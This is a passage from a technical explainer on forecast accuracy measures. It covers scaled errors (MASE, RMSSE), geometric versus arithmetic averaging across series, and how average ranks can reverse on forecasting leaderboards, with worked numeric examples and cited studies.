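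Dividing a method's MASE by the naive forecast's MASE over the same test period shows whether the method beat the naive forecast. The scaling factor cancels, leaving the relative MAE. For the lubricant sales, this is 0.44/0.20, or about 2.2.

### Why a forecast of zero can win

In the lubricant example, the forecast of zero sales scores better than the other forecast, even though it would be useless to anyone deciding how much to stock. MASE has this problem because it is based on the absolute error.

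Suppose a forecaster raises a forecast by a small amount $\delta$. The absolute error falls by $\delta$ if the outcome is above the forecast and rises by $\delta$ if it is below. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely than not to be higher. The expected error is lowest when the outcome is equally likely to be above or below the forecast, which makes the median the best forecast. Dividing by the scale doesn't change this, since the scale is constant for the series.

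When more than half of the values are zero, the median is zero. For example, a spare part with a demand of 5 in 30% of periods and no demand in the rest has a median demand of zero and a mean demand of 1.5.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 |
| 1.5 (the mean) | 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.1 | 0.7 × 2.25 + 0.3 × 12.25 = 5.25 |

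Forecasting the mean gives an absolute error 40% higher than forecasting zero. If demand occurs with probability $p$, the mean's expected absolute error is $2(1-p)$ times that of the zero forecast. The zero forecast therefore has the lower expected error whenever $p$ is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as demand becomes rarer.

A forecast of zero can also have the lowest absolute error under ordinary models of demand. *Error measures* uses three series of counts from Poisson distributions with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. All three have a median of zero, so a forecast of zero has the lowest expected MASE on each. In a simulated example from *Modern Forecasting*, about 60% of the values are zero and the others average 30. On 50 test values, the zero forecast has an MAE of 12.4, against 15.4 for the historical mean, but the historical mean has the lower mean squared error, at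 265 against 418.

The problem also affects series without zeros. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster, the statistician, knows the process and forecasts its true mean each day. Another, the pessimist, always forecasts 0.05. The pessimist still has a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician lost only because the median, not the mean, minimizes expected absolute error. When the statistician forecasts the median instead, the MAE drops to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that an evaluator should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean.

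The median also causes trouble when forecasts have to add up. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example of two products whose demands are unrelated but have the same skewed distribution, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The best forecast of their total under MASE is 3.672, but the best forecasts for the two products add up to only 3.356. Under squared error, the best forecasts are 2 for each product and 4 for the total. A retailer who wants store forecasts to match the regional total can't expect the lowest MASE at both levels unless demand is symmetric.

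Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Kolassa argues in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020) that anyone who uses several error measures needs a separate forecast for each. On this view, it also makes little sense to fit a model with squared errors and then judge it by absolute errors. Hewamalage and colleagues also cite Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), who found that most measures agreed on the best methods in large samples, and that using one measure to fit the models and another to judge them had little effect on accuracy. These findings are reassuring for roughly symmetric series, where the mean and median nearly coincide. They don't help with a spare part that sells in 30% of months, because a larger sample only makes the advantage of forecasting zero more certain.

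### The squared version

The usual reply is to keep the scaling and replace the absolute errors by squared ones. The result is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which the M5-competition used:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(e_{T+1}^2 + \dots + e_{T+H}^2)/H}{(d_{m+1}^2 + \dots + d_T^2)/(T-m)}}$$

Here $e_{T+h}$ is a forecast error in the test period, and $d_t = y_t - y_{t-m}$ is a change in the training period. RMSSE also does not depend on the unit of measurement, for the same reason. The mean minimizes the expected squared error, so for the spare part the forecast of 1.5 should beat a forecast of zero in the long run.

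Even under RMSSE, a short test period can favor a forecast of zero. In the lubricant data, the squared monthly changes average 17.9, and the square root of that average is 4.23. The zero forecast has an RMSSE of 0.24, and the historical mean has 0.28. The gap is much smaller than under MASE, but zero still ranks first because sales fell from 1.33 a month in training to 0.5 in the test year. A forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.20, but nobody could have known that figure in advance.

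Squaring also gives large errors more weight, which is desirable if the evaluator wants methods that anticipate rare, large orders. Hewamalage and colleagues prefer MASE when the large values in the data are recording errors or one-off events.

### Constant and short histories

If every training value is the same, the naive forecast has no errors, so the scale is zero. MASE is then infinite, or undefined if the method's own error is also zero. With a seasonal lag, the same happens when each season repeats the previous one exactly. *Error measures* includes a small series that alternates between 10 and 12. If the training period follows that pattern, the scale is 2 with a lag of 1, and a flat forecast of 11 has a MASE of 0.5. With a lag of 2, the scale is zero and the same forecast has an infinite MASE.

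Evaluators handle a zero scale in different ways. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the MASE as undefined and records such cases separately. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) adds a small constant to every denominator. This always gives a result, but the result can be meaningless. If the constant is 0.00001, an error of 1 on a flat series has a MASE of 100,000. The constant also makes the MASE depend partly on the series' units, because it stays the same when the series is rescaled. The effect is negligible for most series, but it can determine the MASE of nearly flat ones.

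A nearly constant history is harder to notice, because the formula still gives a value. Suppose a product sold one unit in 24 months. If the sale was somewhere in the middle, there were two changes of 1, and the scale is 2/23, or 0.087. An error of one unit then gives a MASE of 11.5. If the sale was in the last month, there was only one change, and the same error gives a MASE of 23, although the forecast was not twice as bad.

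Short histories make the scale unreliable even when the series varies normally. The scale averages $T - m$ differences, so a monthly series with 14 training values and a lag of 12 has only two. If both happen to be small, every method will look poor on that series. With 12 values or fewer, there are no differences to average, and the evaluator has to use a shorter lag or leave the series out.

### The choice of lag

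Hyndman and Koehler scaled errors by the mean absolute error of the one-step naive forecast. Many later evaluations use a seasonal lag instead but still call the measure the mean absolute scaled error. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that the original proposal used a lag of $m = 1$, but uses 12 for monthly data and 4 for quarterly data. *Foundation or Formula?* uses a seasonal lag for its simulated seasonal series, a lag of 1 for its other simulated series, and a lag of 12 for all its real series from the M4-competition. In *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues also scale by past seasonal differences.

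The choice can change the value of MASE by a factor of ten. Take two years of quarterly sales:

10, 20, 40, 20, 12, 21, 41, 22

The absolute changes from quarter to quarter average 15.1, while those from the same quarter a year earlier average 1.5. A method with a test MAE of 3 therefore has a MASE of 0.20 with a lag of 1 and 2.0 with a lag of 4, so the same forecasts look excellent or poor depending on the lag. The seasonal lag is the better choice here because a forecast that ignores such an obvious seasonal pattern is too easy to beat.

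On a series with a trend but no seasonality, a seasonal lag makes the comparison too easy. If sales rise by about 10 a month, the scale is about 10 with a lag of 1 and about 120 with a lag of 12. An evaluator who uses a lag of 12 for all monthly data will get very low scaled errors on the trending, non-seasonal series.

A MASE of 0.8 in one paper can't be compared with a MASE of 0.9 in another unless both used the same lag, horizon and training data. Two methods can still be compared by the ratio of their MASEs on the same series, because both have the same denominator. When an evaluator averages MASE over many series, the lag also affects how much each series counts.

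### Breaks in level

Using MASE assumes that the training period is a reasonable guide to how variable the test period will be, and a sudden change in the series can make that false. Suppose a product sells about 50 units a month, with a typical month-to-month change of 2, and sales jump to 80 when a competitor closes just as the test period begins. The naive forecast stays at 50 and is off by about 30, which gives a MASE of 15. A method that forecasts 60 has a MASE of 10. Its error is a third smaller than the naive forecast's, but a reader who sees only the 10 would think the method had failed badly.

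Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose MASE is above 1 after such a break, so it seems worse than the seasonal naive forecast. But in the test period, the seasonal naive forecast has the larger error. The relative MAE works better here because the break affects both the method and the baseline.

A structural break in the training period can also distort the scaled error. If sales of a product were erratic in the first year and steady afterwards, the early months raise the scale, and errors that are large by recent standards look small. The evaluator could calculate the scale from recent data only, but would then have fewer differences to average.

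### When to use scaled errors

The review by Hewamalage and colleagues includes a checklist of which error measures suit which kinds of series, with the following advice on the two scaled measures.

| Type of series | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Stable counts well above zero | With caution | With caution |
| Seasonal | With caution | With caution |
| Trending, or close to a random walk | Suitable | Suitable |
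| Changing variance | Suitable | Suitable |
| Break in level within training | With caution | With caution |
| Break in level at the start of the test period or during it | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Intermittent | Unsuitable | With caution |
| Outliers that should have little influence | Suitable | Unsuitable |

The caution about stable series applies to those that swing back and forth, such as the one alternating between 10 and 12. The naive forecast repeats the last value, so it always misses by 2. This makes the scale large, and even a mediocre method gets a low MASE. For seasonal series, the caution is to choose a baseline that captures the season.

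MASE almost always gives a finite value for an intermittent series, one with many zeros, and this was one of the original arguments for using it. But on such series it favors forecasts that are too low to be useful.

The checklist helps less with breaks, because an evaluator can't know before the test period whether one will occur. Excluding series with breaks afterwards would remove some of the hardest cases and could favor methods that react badly to change. A more careful approach is to report the relative MAE alongside MASE and examine any series where MASE is very large for every method.

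When the series share no meaningful scale, Hewamalage and colleagues consider it more robust to calculate the MAE on each series and rank the methods by it. Ranking doesn't require an estimate of the scale, but it ignores how large the errors are.

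## Averaging scaled errors across series

Each forecasting method has one mean absolute scaled error (MASE) per series, and evaluators usually report the plain average of these values. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object that this average favors the baseline and that a few series can determine its value. They recommend a geometric mean instead, which also has weaknesses.

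### The average as a mean of ratios

Suppose a method makes $n_i$ test forecasts on series $i$, with a mean absolute error of $\text{MAE}_i$, and the scale of the series is $s_i$. The average of all its absolute scaled errors is

$$\text{mean MASE} = \frac{1}{\sum_i n_i}\sum_i \sum_t \frac{|e_{i,t}|}{s_i} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{s_i}$$

The second step works because every forecast of a series has the same scale, and the absolute errors on series $i$ add up to $n_i \times \text{MAE}_i$. The mean MASE is therefore an arithmetic mean of ratios, weighted by the number of test forecasts for each series. If all the test periods are equally long, it is the unweighted mean.

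In the formula, an error of one unit on series $i$ adds $1/s_i$ to the sum. In the earlier shop example, the scales were 2 for the slow seller and 120 for the fast one, so a one-unit error counts 60 times as much on the slow seller.

### Halving one error and doubling another

Davydenko and Fildes describe a method that halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the naive forecast looks better even though the two changes are equal and opposite in relative terms. In general, reducing the baseline's error from $A$ to $B$ lowers that series' ratio by $1 - B/A$, while increasing it from $B$ to $A$ raises the ratio by $A/B - 1$, which is always more. The ratio can fall at most 1 below the baseline's value of 1, but it can rise above it without limit.

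This objection is strongest when the denominator is the baseline's error on the same test forecasts. The errors of two equally good methods will then differ by chance. If a ratio of 2 is as likely as a ratio of 0.5, the expected ratio is above 1 whichever method is the baseline.

The objection is weaker for MASE, because its scale comes from the training period and is the same for every method. Suppose two series both have a scale of 1. The naive forecast has test errors of 2 and 1, and another method has 1 and 2. The second method halves the error on one series and doubles it on the other, yet both methods have a mean MASE of 1.5. Equal and opposite differences in scaled error cancel in the mean MASE, whereas Davydenko and Fildes want equal and opposite ratios to cancel. Comparing a method's mean MASE with that of the naive forecast, instead of with 1, removes the baseline's built-in advantage.

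It doesn't help with Davydenko and Fildes's second objection, which concerns series with very small scales. Suppose one method has a MASE of 0.8 on 99 series and 60 on a series that was almost constant in training. A second method has 0.85 on the 99 series and 50 on the last. The second method has the lower mean, 1.34 compared with 1.39, because of that one series, even though it did worse on the other 99. Davydenko and Fildes found very large scaled errors in their own data, mostly on short series where the naive errors in training happened to be small.

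### The geometric mean of relative errors

Their alternative, the average relative MAE (AvgRelMAE), is the weighted geometric mean of the relative MAEs on the individual series:

$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i n_i \ln r_i}{\sum_i n_i}\right), \qquad r_i = \frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\text{MAE}_i^{\,b}}$$

A value of 0.9 means that the method's MAE is 10% lower than the baseline's on average. A halving and a doubling now cancel.

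The geometric mean of relative absolute errors (GMRAE) takes a ratio for every forecast. AvgRelMAE averages the errors within each series before dividing, so one perfect forecast doesn't make the result zero or undefined, and tiny errors have less influence. With only one forecast per series, the two measures are the same. Davydenko and Fildes report that the distortion from differently shaped error distributions shrinks quickly as forecasts are added and is negligible with more than four per series.

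The geometric mean also has the advantage that the choice of baseline can't change the order of the methods. Let $E_{ij}$ be the MAE of method $j$ on series $i$, let $b$ be the baseline, and let the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The score of method $j$ is

$$G_j = \prod_i \left(\frac{E_{ij}}{E_{ib}}\right)^{w_i} = \frac{\prod_i E_{ij}^{\,w_i}}{\prod_i E_{ib}^{\,w_i}}$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every method, so a new baseline multiplies all the scores by the same factor and leaves their order and ratios unchanged. The proof requires every error to be positive. In an arithmetic mean, $\sum_i w_i E_{ij}/E_{ib}$, the baseline's errors stay inside the sum and act as weights, so a new baseline changes how much each series counts.

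Fleming and Wallace made this argument in 1986 about comparing computer speeds, and forecasters still rely on it. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* gives it as the reason for taking a geometric mean of MASE ratios. An example with two methods, P and R, shows what can go wrong without the geometric mean.

| | Series 1 | Series 2 | Arithmetic mean of ratios | Geometric mean of ratios |
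|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE of P | 3 | 10 | | |
| MAE of R | 6 | 4 | | |
| R relative to P | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| P relative to R | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 |

The arithmetic mean makes P seem better when P is the baseline (R's mean is 1.2) and R seem better when R is the baseline (P's mean is 1.5). The geometric mean favors R with either baseline.

The lag used to scale the errors can change which method has the lower mean MASE. Suppose method P has mean absolute errors of 3 and 10 on two monthly series, and method R has 6 and 4. The average absolute change from month to month is 3 on the first series and 10 on the second, and the average absolute change from a year earlier is 6 and 4. With a lag of 1, the mean MASE is 1 for P and 1.2 for R. With a lag of 12, it is 1.5 for P and 1 for R.

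If the evaluator takes a geometric mean over series, MASE, the relative MAE and the raw MAE rank the methods in the same order, because the scale of each series cancels when methods are compared. Scaling then changes only the size of the averages. The lag used to compute the MASE scale still matters in benchmarks that average MASE within each task before taking the geometric mean.

### Expert adjustments to 412 product forecasts

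Davydenko and Fildes tried the measures on the data mentioned earlier, 6,882 monthly observations of 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care goods. Each month, software predicted the next month's demand for each product, and the company's experts could change the forecast. They changed 4,779 of the forecasts (69%) and raised about seven in ten of those. Davydenko and Fildes wanted to know whether the changes made the forecasts more accurate.

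Each cell in the table gives the error of the software's forecasts, then the error of the experts' versions. The GMRAE and AvgRelMAE use the software's forecasts as the baseline, so the software's value is 1 on both measures. A trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share of the most extreme values.

| Measure | Raised forecasts | Lowered forecasts | All changed forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% | 47.9% → 56.9% |
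| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 31.0% → 40.6% | 48.7% → 30.1% | 34.5% → 37.2% |
| Median percentage error | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% | 25.0% → 20.0% |
| MAE divided by mean demand | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| The same, 5% trimmed | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.21 | 0.33 → 0.31 |
| MASE | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| GMRAE | 1 → 0.93 | 1 → 0.70 | 1 → 0.86 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1 → 0.96 | 1 → 0.71 | 1 → 0.90 |

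By every measure, the experts improved the forecasts they lowered. For the forecasts they raised, the result depends on the measure. Their changes made accuracy much worse by MAPE, made no difference by MASE, and reduced the error by 4% by AvgRelMAE. Slightly more than half of the raised forecasts (53.5%) moved closer to the actual value, compared with 66.1% of the lowered ones.

Davydenko and Fildes have a good explanation for the MAPE result. Raising a forecast helped most when demand turned out high and did most harm when it turned out low. MAPE divides by actual demand, so it understates the improvements and overstates the harm. For lowered forecasts the pattern was the opposite, so MAPE made the experts' adjustments look better than they were.

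The evidence against MASE is weaker. Over all the changed forecasts, MASE fell from 0.96 to 0.90, an improvement of about 6%, compared with 10% by AvgRelMAE. If both measures cover the same series with the same weights, the difference comes entirely from the way of averaging, because dividing the geometric mean of the series' MASEs after the changes by the one before gives AvgRelMAE exactly. Both measures show that the experts helped overall, and their results conflict only on whether raising forecasts helped slightly or not at all. In their later chapter, Davydenko and Fildes tested the 4% improvement that AvgRelMAE shows for raised forecasts and found it statistically significant at the 5% level. They also consider the scaled errors too skewed to support firm conclusions. But nobody recorded what the errors cost the company, so the data can't show which measure gave the right answer.

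### Errors close to zero

Davydenko and Fildes state that AvgRelMAE requires every MAE to be above zero. As with GMRAE, one zero can make the whole mean zero or infinite, but an MAE is zero only if the method or the baseline forecasts an entire series perfectly. This was unlikely in their data, where only about 1% of individual forecasts were exactly right. It is more likely when a series is flat or all zeros in the test period.

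A near-perfect result on one series can distort the geometric mean almost as badly. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a model can do very well on one series and badly on all the others, and still have the lowest geometric mean. Suppose a method's error is twice the baseline's on nine series and 0.0001 times the baseline's on the tenth. The geometric mean of these ratios is 0.74, so the method would appear to beat the baseline by 26%.

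Some evaluators therefore clip the ratios to fixed limits, as Armstrong and Collopy did. Shchur and colleagues use limits of 0.01 and 100 in *fev-bench*. In the example, these limits raise the smallest ratio to 0.01 and the geometric mean to 1.18, which puts the baseline ahead again, a more sensible result.

But Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that the proof about baselines holds only while all the ratios stay within the clipping limits. Suppose two methods have errors of 0.001 and 0.005 on one series, and the baseline's error there is 1. Clipping raises both ratios to 0.01, so the first method's advantage disappears and the other series decide the order. If the baseline's error were 0.01, the ratios would be 0.1 and 0.5, and the first method's advantage would count in full.

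*This Time is Different* (2025) introduces BOOM, a benchmark of data from monitoring computer systems, in which some series stay constant for long stretches and models sometimes forecast them perfectly. BOOM uses a shifted geometric mean, which typically adds a small constant to every value, takes the geometric mean and then subtracts the constant. The result can depend heavily on the constant. With nine ratios of 2 and one of zero, a constant of 0.00001 gives 0.59, and a constant of 0.01 gives 1.17. BOOM separates out series whose naive error in training is zero or extremely small, so they can't distort the main result. It takes the arithmetic mean of their unscaled errors, which depends on the units of each series.

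### Large failures

The geometric mean reduces the influence of very large ratios, and whether that is good depends on why they are large. For example, suppose one method has a relative MAE of 0.9 on all ten series, and another has 0.7 on nine and 8 on the tenth. Their arithmetic means are 0.90 and 1.43, which puts the first method well ahead, but their geometric means are 0.90 and 0.89, which puts the second slightly ahead.

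If the 8 comes from a tiny baseline error on a product that hardly matters, the geometric mean gives the more reasonable result. But if the tenth series is a hospital's demand for blood, and the method failed to predict a surge that the baseline predicted, most users would prefer the method that never failed badly, and the arithmetic mean reflects that preference. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from a single summary and has to look at the series itself.

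The median reduces the influence of the failure more than the geometric mean does because, like the average rank, it ignores the failure's size. The second method's median is 0.7, and so is its trimmed mean after dropping the highest and lowest of the ten ratios.

Measures such as percentage and scaled errors can't fall below zero but can be extremely high. Dropping equal numbers of values from both ends therefore biases the mean downward, because the values at the top are much farther from it. In the study of 412 products, trimming just 2% lowered the MAPE of the experts' forecasts from 56.9% to 37.2%, and trimming 5% reversed the overall result for the MAE divided by mean demand. Trimming works better on the logarithms of relative MAEs, which are more evenly spread around their center. Trimming 5% of them only moved AvgRelMAE from 0.90 to 0.89.

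The choice between mean and median doesn't always matter much. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of a marketplace for technical repair and installation work. They used the squared version of the scaled error (RMSSE). DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, had the lowest mean (0.806) and the second-lowest median (0.523), just behind Google's pretrained model TimesFM 2.5 (0.519). IMAPA, a method for intermittent demand, had the best average rank. DeepAR's lead in the mean is less certain because it could forecast only the 10,341 of 11,516 cases with enough history, while TimesFM and IMAPA forecast all of them.

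### Weighting series by their value

AvgRelMAE weights each series by its number of forecasts, not by its importance. Halving the error on a product that sells ten units a year counts as much as halving it on the firm's main product, if both have the same number of forecasts. An evaluator can instead weight each product by its share of revenue, and the order of methods will still not depend on the baseline. The organizers of a competition for the grocery chain Corporación Favorita, for example, gave perishable goods a weight of 1.25 and everything else a weight of 1, as Hewamalage and colleagues describe.

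However, weighting a geometric mean doesn't make it proportional to total cost. Smith's *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) showed this with an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, in which three processors run two programs.

| Running time | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (weight 0.6) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2 (weight 0.4) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
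| Weighted arithmetic mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the most total time but has the lowest geometric mean. Smith accepted that the geometric mean ranks the processors in the same order whatever the baseline, but called it "consistently wrong" for anyone who cares about total time. The same would be true if the table gave the cost of two or three forecasting methods' errors on two products.

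Smith's solution was to add up each forecasting method's errors across all the series, then divide by the baseline's total. As with the geometric mean, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the order of the methods, because every total has the same divisor. A firm that can express its forecast errors in money should use this approach. Errors in river levels, hospital admissions and electricity prices can't be added up because they have no common unit, so the geometric mean is easier to defend for such a collection.

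Weighting by value may also change less than expected. The marketplace that Islam and Mohammed studied was using a simple method, last year's value for the same month adjusted for recent growth. This method ranked 23rd of 25 when all customers counted equally, and 20th when they were weighted by their average spending. Yet it ranked second of 19 at forecasting the marketplace's total. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and forecast dates, it was again second on the total but 17th on individual customers. The ups and downs of individual customers largely cancel in the total, which leaves a smooth seasonal series that a simple method can forecast well. A firm that plans around its total sales should therefore test forecasts of the total directly, because weighted errors on individual customers don't measure how well a method forecasts the total.

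## Ranking methods within each series and averaging the ranks

Both the arithmetic and the geometric mean depend on the size of the errors, so one extreme value can change the result. An evaluator can avoid this by recording only how the methods rank on each series.

### The procedure

1. Calculate every method's error on the series, such as its mean absolute error (MAE).
2. Order the methods from smallest error to largest, and number the places from 1.
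3. Give tied methods the average of the places they share. Two methods that tie for second and third place both get 2.5.
4. Do the same for every series, then average each method's places.

With $M$ methods, the ranks on each series add up to $M(M+1)/2$, so the average ranks have a mean of $(M+1)/2$. A method's average rank can improve only if another's worsens. Halving every method's errors would not change any rank.

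Ranking methods within each series requires no scaling, because MAE, relative MAE and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) all give the same ranks on a single series. The choice of lag for MASE can reverse the order of two methods' mean MASEs, but it doesn't affect their ranks. If the training period is constant, the evaluator can still rank the methods by MAE. However, ranking doesn't correct the faults of the error measure. On a series where most values are zero, a useless forecast of zero can still come first by MAE.

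Scaling matters again when an evaluator ranks methods on whole datasets. The shop with a slow seller and a fast seller is a dataset of two series. Method Q has the lower average MAE, and the naive forecast has the lower mean MASE, so the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders for the shop. If the evaluator ranks the methods on each product instead, each method ranks first on one product, so both have an average rank of 1.5.

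The unit also determines how much each dataset counts. GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, orders its entries by their average rank on MASE. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, point out that its 97 rankings come from 28 datasets, because it uses some datasets at several frequencies and horizons. Four datasets supply eight rankings each, so each has eight times the influence of a dataset that appears once.

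Every method also needs a result on every series. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task in *fev-bench*, Shchur and colleagues give it the error of the seasonal naive forecast, so the two tie on that task.

### Three methods on five series

Suppose three methods have the following MASEs, with their places in brackets.

| | Series 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Series 4 | Series 5 | Mean MASE | Average rank |
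|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (1) | 1.10 (3) | 9.00 (3) | 2.50 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.82 (2) | 0.90 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.90 (3) | 1.00 (2) | 1.20 (2) | 0.98 | 2.6 |

B is best on both criteria, but the two criteria order A and C differently. A's mean MASE is more than twice C's because A scored 9.00 on series 5, yet A has a much better average rank. If A had scored 1.30 on that series, its mean MASE would be 0.96, slightly better than C's, but no rank would change because A would still be last there.

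People call ranks robust because a change in the results on one of the $R$ series can move a method's average rank by at most $(M-1)/R$, which is 0.4 in this example. There is no limit to how far the same change can move the mean MASE.

The same difference shows up in real benchmarks. Sikder and Pillutla compared all 45 pairs of entries in GIFT-Eval's top ten and estimated how much of the uncertainty in each comparison came from a single dataset. With the geometric mean of the scaled errors, one dataset accounted for more than half of the estimated variance in 28 pairs, most often a solar power dataset. With average ranks, this happened in only three pairs.

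Ranks are also non-parametric, meaning they require no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, list this among the attractions of rank-based comparisons, along with not needing errors to be comparable across datasets. Averaging ranks still involves a judgment about what matters, because it treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third on every series.

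That judgment is hardest to defend when methods are nearly tied. A beats B on the first three series by only 0.02. If A's MASE on each of them were 0.83 instead of 0.80, its mean MASE would rise from 2.50 to just 2.52, but its average rank would worsen from 1.8 to 2.4, and B would be first on every series. Changes of 0.03 on three series therefore affect the ranking substantially, while a change of 7.70 on series 5 doesn't affect it. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) likewise notes that average ranks limit the effect of outliers but may amplify small differences.

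An evaluator could count differences below some threshold as ties, but the methods may then have no consistent order. With a threshold of 0.03, MASEs of 0.80 and 0.82 tie, and so do 0.82 and 0.84, but 0.80 beats 0.84.

Average ranks also favor consistent methods. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) adds an imaginary model to TabArena, a benchmark for predictions from tables of data, and places it sixth on every dataset. The model can come first overall because the others do well on some datasets and badly on others. That result is sensible for a firm that wants to use one method everywhere, but a firm that can choose a different method for each dataset would never choose this model, because it is never the best.

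### When another method enters

In the example, B has a better average rank than A, 1.6 against 1.8. If the evaluator removes C, A's average rank becomes 1.4 and B's stays at 1.6, so A is now ahead even though neither method's forecasts have changed. This is usually called rank reversal.

Adding a new method increases every existing method's average rank by the share of series on which the new method beats it, counting a tie as half. C beats A on two of the five series and never beats B, so adding C increases A's average rank by 0.4 and leaves B's unchanged. Two existing methods change places if the better-ranked one's increase exceeds the other's by more than the original gap between their average ranks.

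Benavoli and colleagues constructed an example with a much larger effect. Algorithms A and B have the same average accuracy, and each is better on 10 of 20 datasets, so their average ranks are equal when only these two are compared. Adding three more algorithms gives B an average rank of 2.5 and A an average rank of 4. On the 10 datasets where B is better than A, all three added algorithms rank between them, so B is first and A is fifth. On the other 10, none of the added algorithms ranks between them, with A third and B fourth.

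They also describe how this could happen in an ordinary research paper. A researcher compares a new method with an established one and includes several weaker versions of the new method. On series where the new method loses to the established one, it comes second. Where it wins, its weaker versions also beat the established method, which comes last. If there are three weaker versions and the two main methods each win on half the series, the new method has an average rank of 1.5 and the established one has 3. The weaker versions may be there for a good reason, such as showing which parts of the method matter, but they still distort the comparison.

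Sikder and Pillutla measured how often rank reversal happens on public benchmarks. They replayed each benchmark's history of submissions and looked for pairs of top-ten entries that changed places even though neither entry's results had changed. They skipped any update that altered the evaluation data.

| Benchmark | Measure | Pairs reversed | Updates with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Average rank on MASE | 20 | 14 of 141 |
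| TIME | Average rank on MASE | 13 | 12 of 44 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | Average rank | 8 | 3 of 11 |
| fev-bench | Win rate | 2 | 2 of 30 |

In total, 43 pairs changed places, in 31 of 226 updates. TIME's main table uses a geometric mean, so its 13 reversals affected only a secondary column. A geometric mean of errors relative to a fixed baseline can't produce such reversals, because each entry's value depends only on its own errors and the baseline's. The same is true of the mean MASE.

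The clearest case is from September 7, 2026, when three entries from unrelated organizations joined GIFT-Eval. The order of three existing entries reversed completely.

| Entry | Average rank before | Average rank after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| limix_moe | 20.59 | 22.24 | 1.65 |
| CastStar | 20.76 | 22.23 | 1.47 |
| Falcon-Agent | 20.85 | 22.15 | 1.30 |

Three new methods can add at most three places to another method's rank, so these increases mean that the new methods beat limix_moe in about 55% of comparisons and Falcon-Agent in 43%. The difference was enough to reverse limix_moe's lead of 0.26 places.

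Even adding a copy of an existing entry can change the order. Sikder and Pillutla duplicated GIFT-Eval's 128 displayed entries one at a time, multiplying every error of the copy by 1.000001. The top ten changed order in 42 of the 128 cases. The copy adds no information about forecasting, but it pushes a method down another place wherever the original beat it.

Most of the pairs that changed places on these benchmarks were very close, so a user would probably have lost little by choosing either method. The reversals matter more when a developer advertises a particular place in the ranking. Two versions of one company's model, RacineCast-1 and RacineCast-1-NC, changed places on July 31, 2026, and changed back a week later.

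### Series as voters

Averaging ranks is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting system that Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets no points for last place, one for second-to-last, and so on up to $M-1$ for first. If each series is a voter and each method a candidate, B gets 7 points, A gets 6 and C gets 2. A method's total is $R$ times the difference between $M$ and its average rank, so points and average ranks always put the methods in the same order.

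Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, use the theory of voting to explain rank reversal. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that certain reasonable conditions on a voting system can't all hold together when there are at least three candidates and two voters. Applied to forecasting, the theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of rankings on individual series into one consistent overall ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

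- If every series ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single series always determines the overall ranking.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each series orders A and B.

The last condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. Average ranks satisfy the first two conditions but violate this one, because C's results can decide whether A or B comes first.

Comparing the methods two at a time satisfies independence, because adding or removing a third method can't change how the two compare. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a rule that places one method above another if the first does at least as well on at least half of the tasks. In the example, A beats B on three of the five series and also beats C on three, so A comes first by majority even though B has the better average rank.

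However, majority comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z on one series, Y, Z, X on another, and Z, X, Y on a third. X beats Y on two of the three series, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no method beats both of the others on a majority of series.

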